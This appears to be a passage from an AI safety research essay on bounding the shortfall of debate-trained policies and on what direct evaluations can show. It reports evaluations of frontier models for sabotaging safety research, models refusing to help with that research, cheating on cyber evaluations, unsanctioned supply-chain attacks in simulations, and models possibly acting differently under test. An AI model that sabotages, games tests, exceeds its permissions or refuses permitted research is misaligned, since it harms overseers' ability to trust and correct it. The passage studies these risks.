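A safety argument would not need exact convergence if it could bound the shortfall of the actual policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a suitable measure for penalised games, namely how much the best opponent could gain against a given policy. The best opponent is hard to find, however. If a new debater is trained against the fixed policy, its gain is only a lower bound on the shortfall, and an improvement may exist even if training finds none. Sampling has the same limits. A rebuttal with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each sample has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples,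 and finding it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000. A search is therefore likely to miss the same answers that a KL penalty leaves unlearned.

The remaining option is to measure the trained model and make no claim about convergence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Later tests have been less reassuring. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

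Direct tests work on any policy, whether or not its training converged, and can reveal failures that no theorem predicted. They provide weaker evidence that failures are absent. If 1,000 independent tests find no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that assumes the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The alignment team's agenda similarly says that evidence from current models alone may be too weak for future ones, and proposes combining tests with theory.

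In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases in general for concentrating on whether a finished system passes its tests. They point out that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. For a fine-tuned model, those decisions would include the reference model, the value of β, how the code computes the penalty and the stopping rule. If developers recorded those decisions and the final KL divergence, others could at least check which of these arguments applies.
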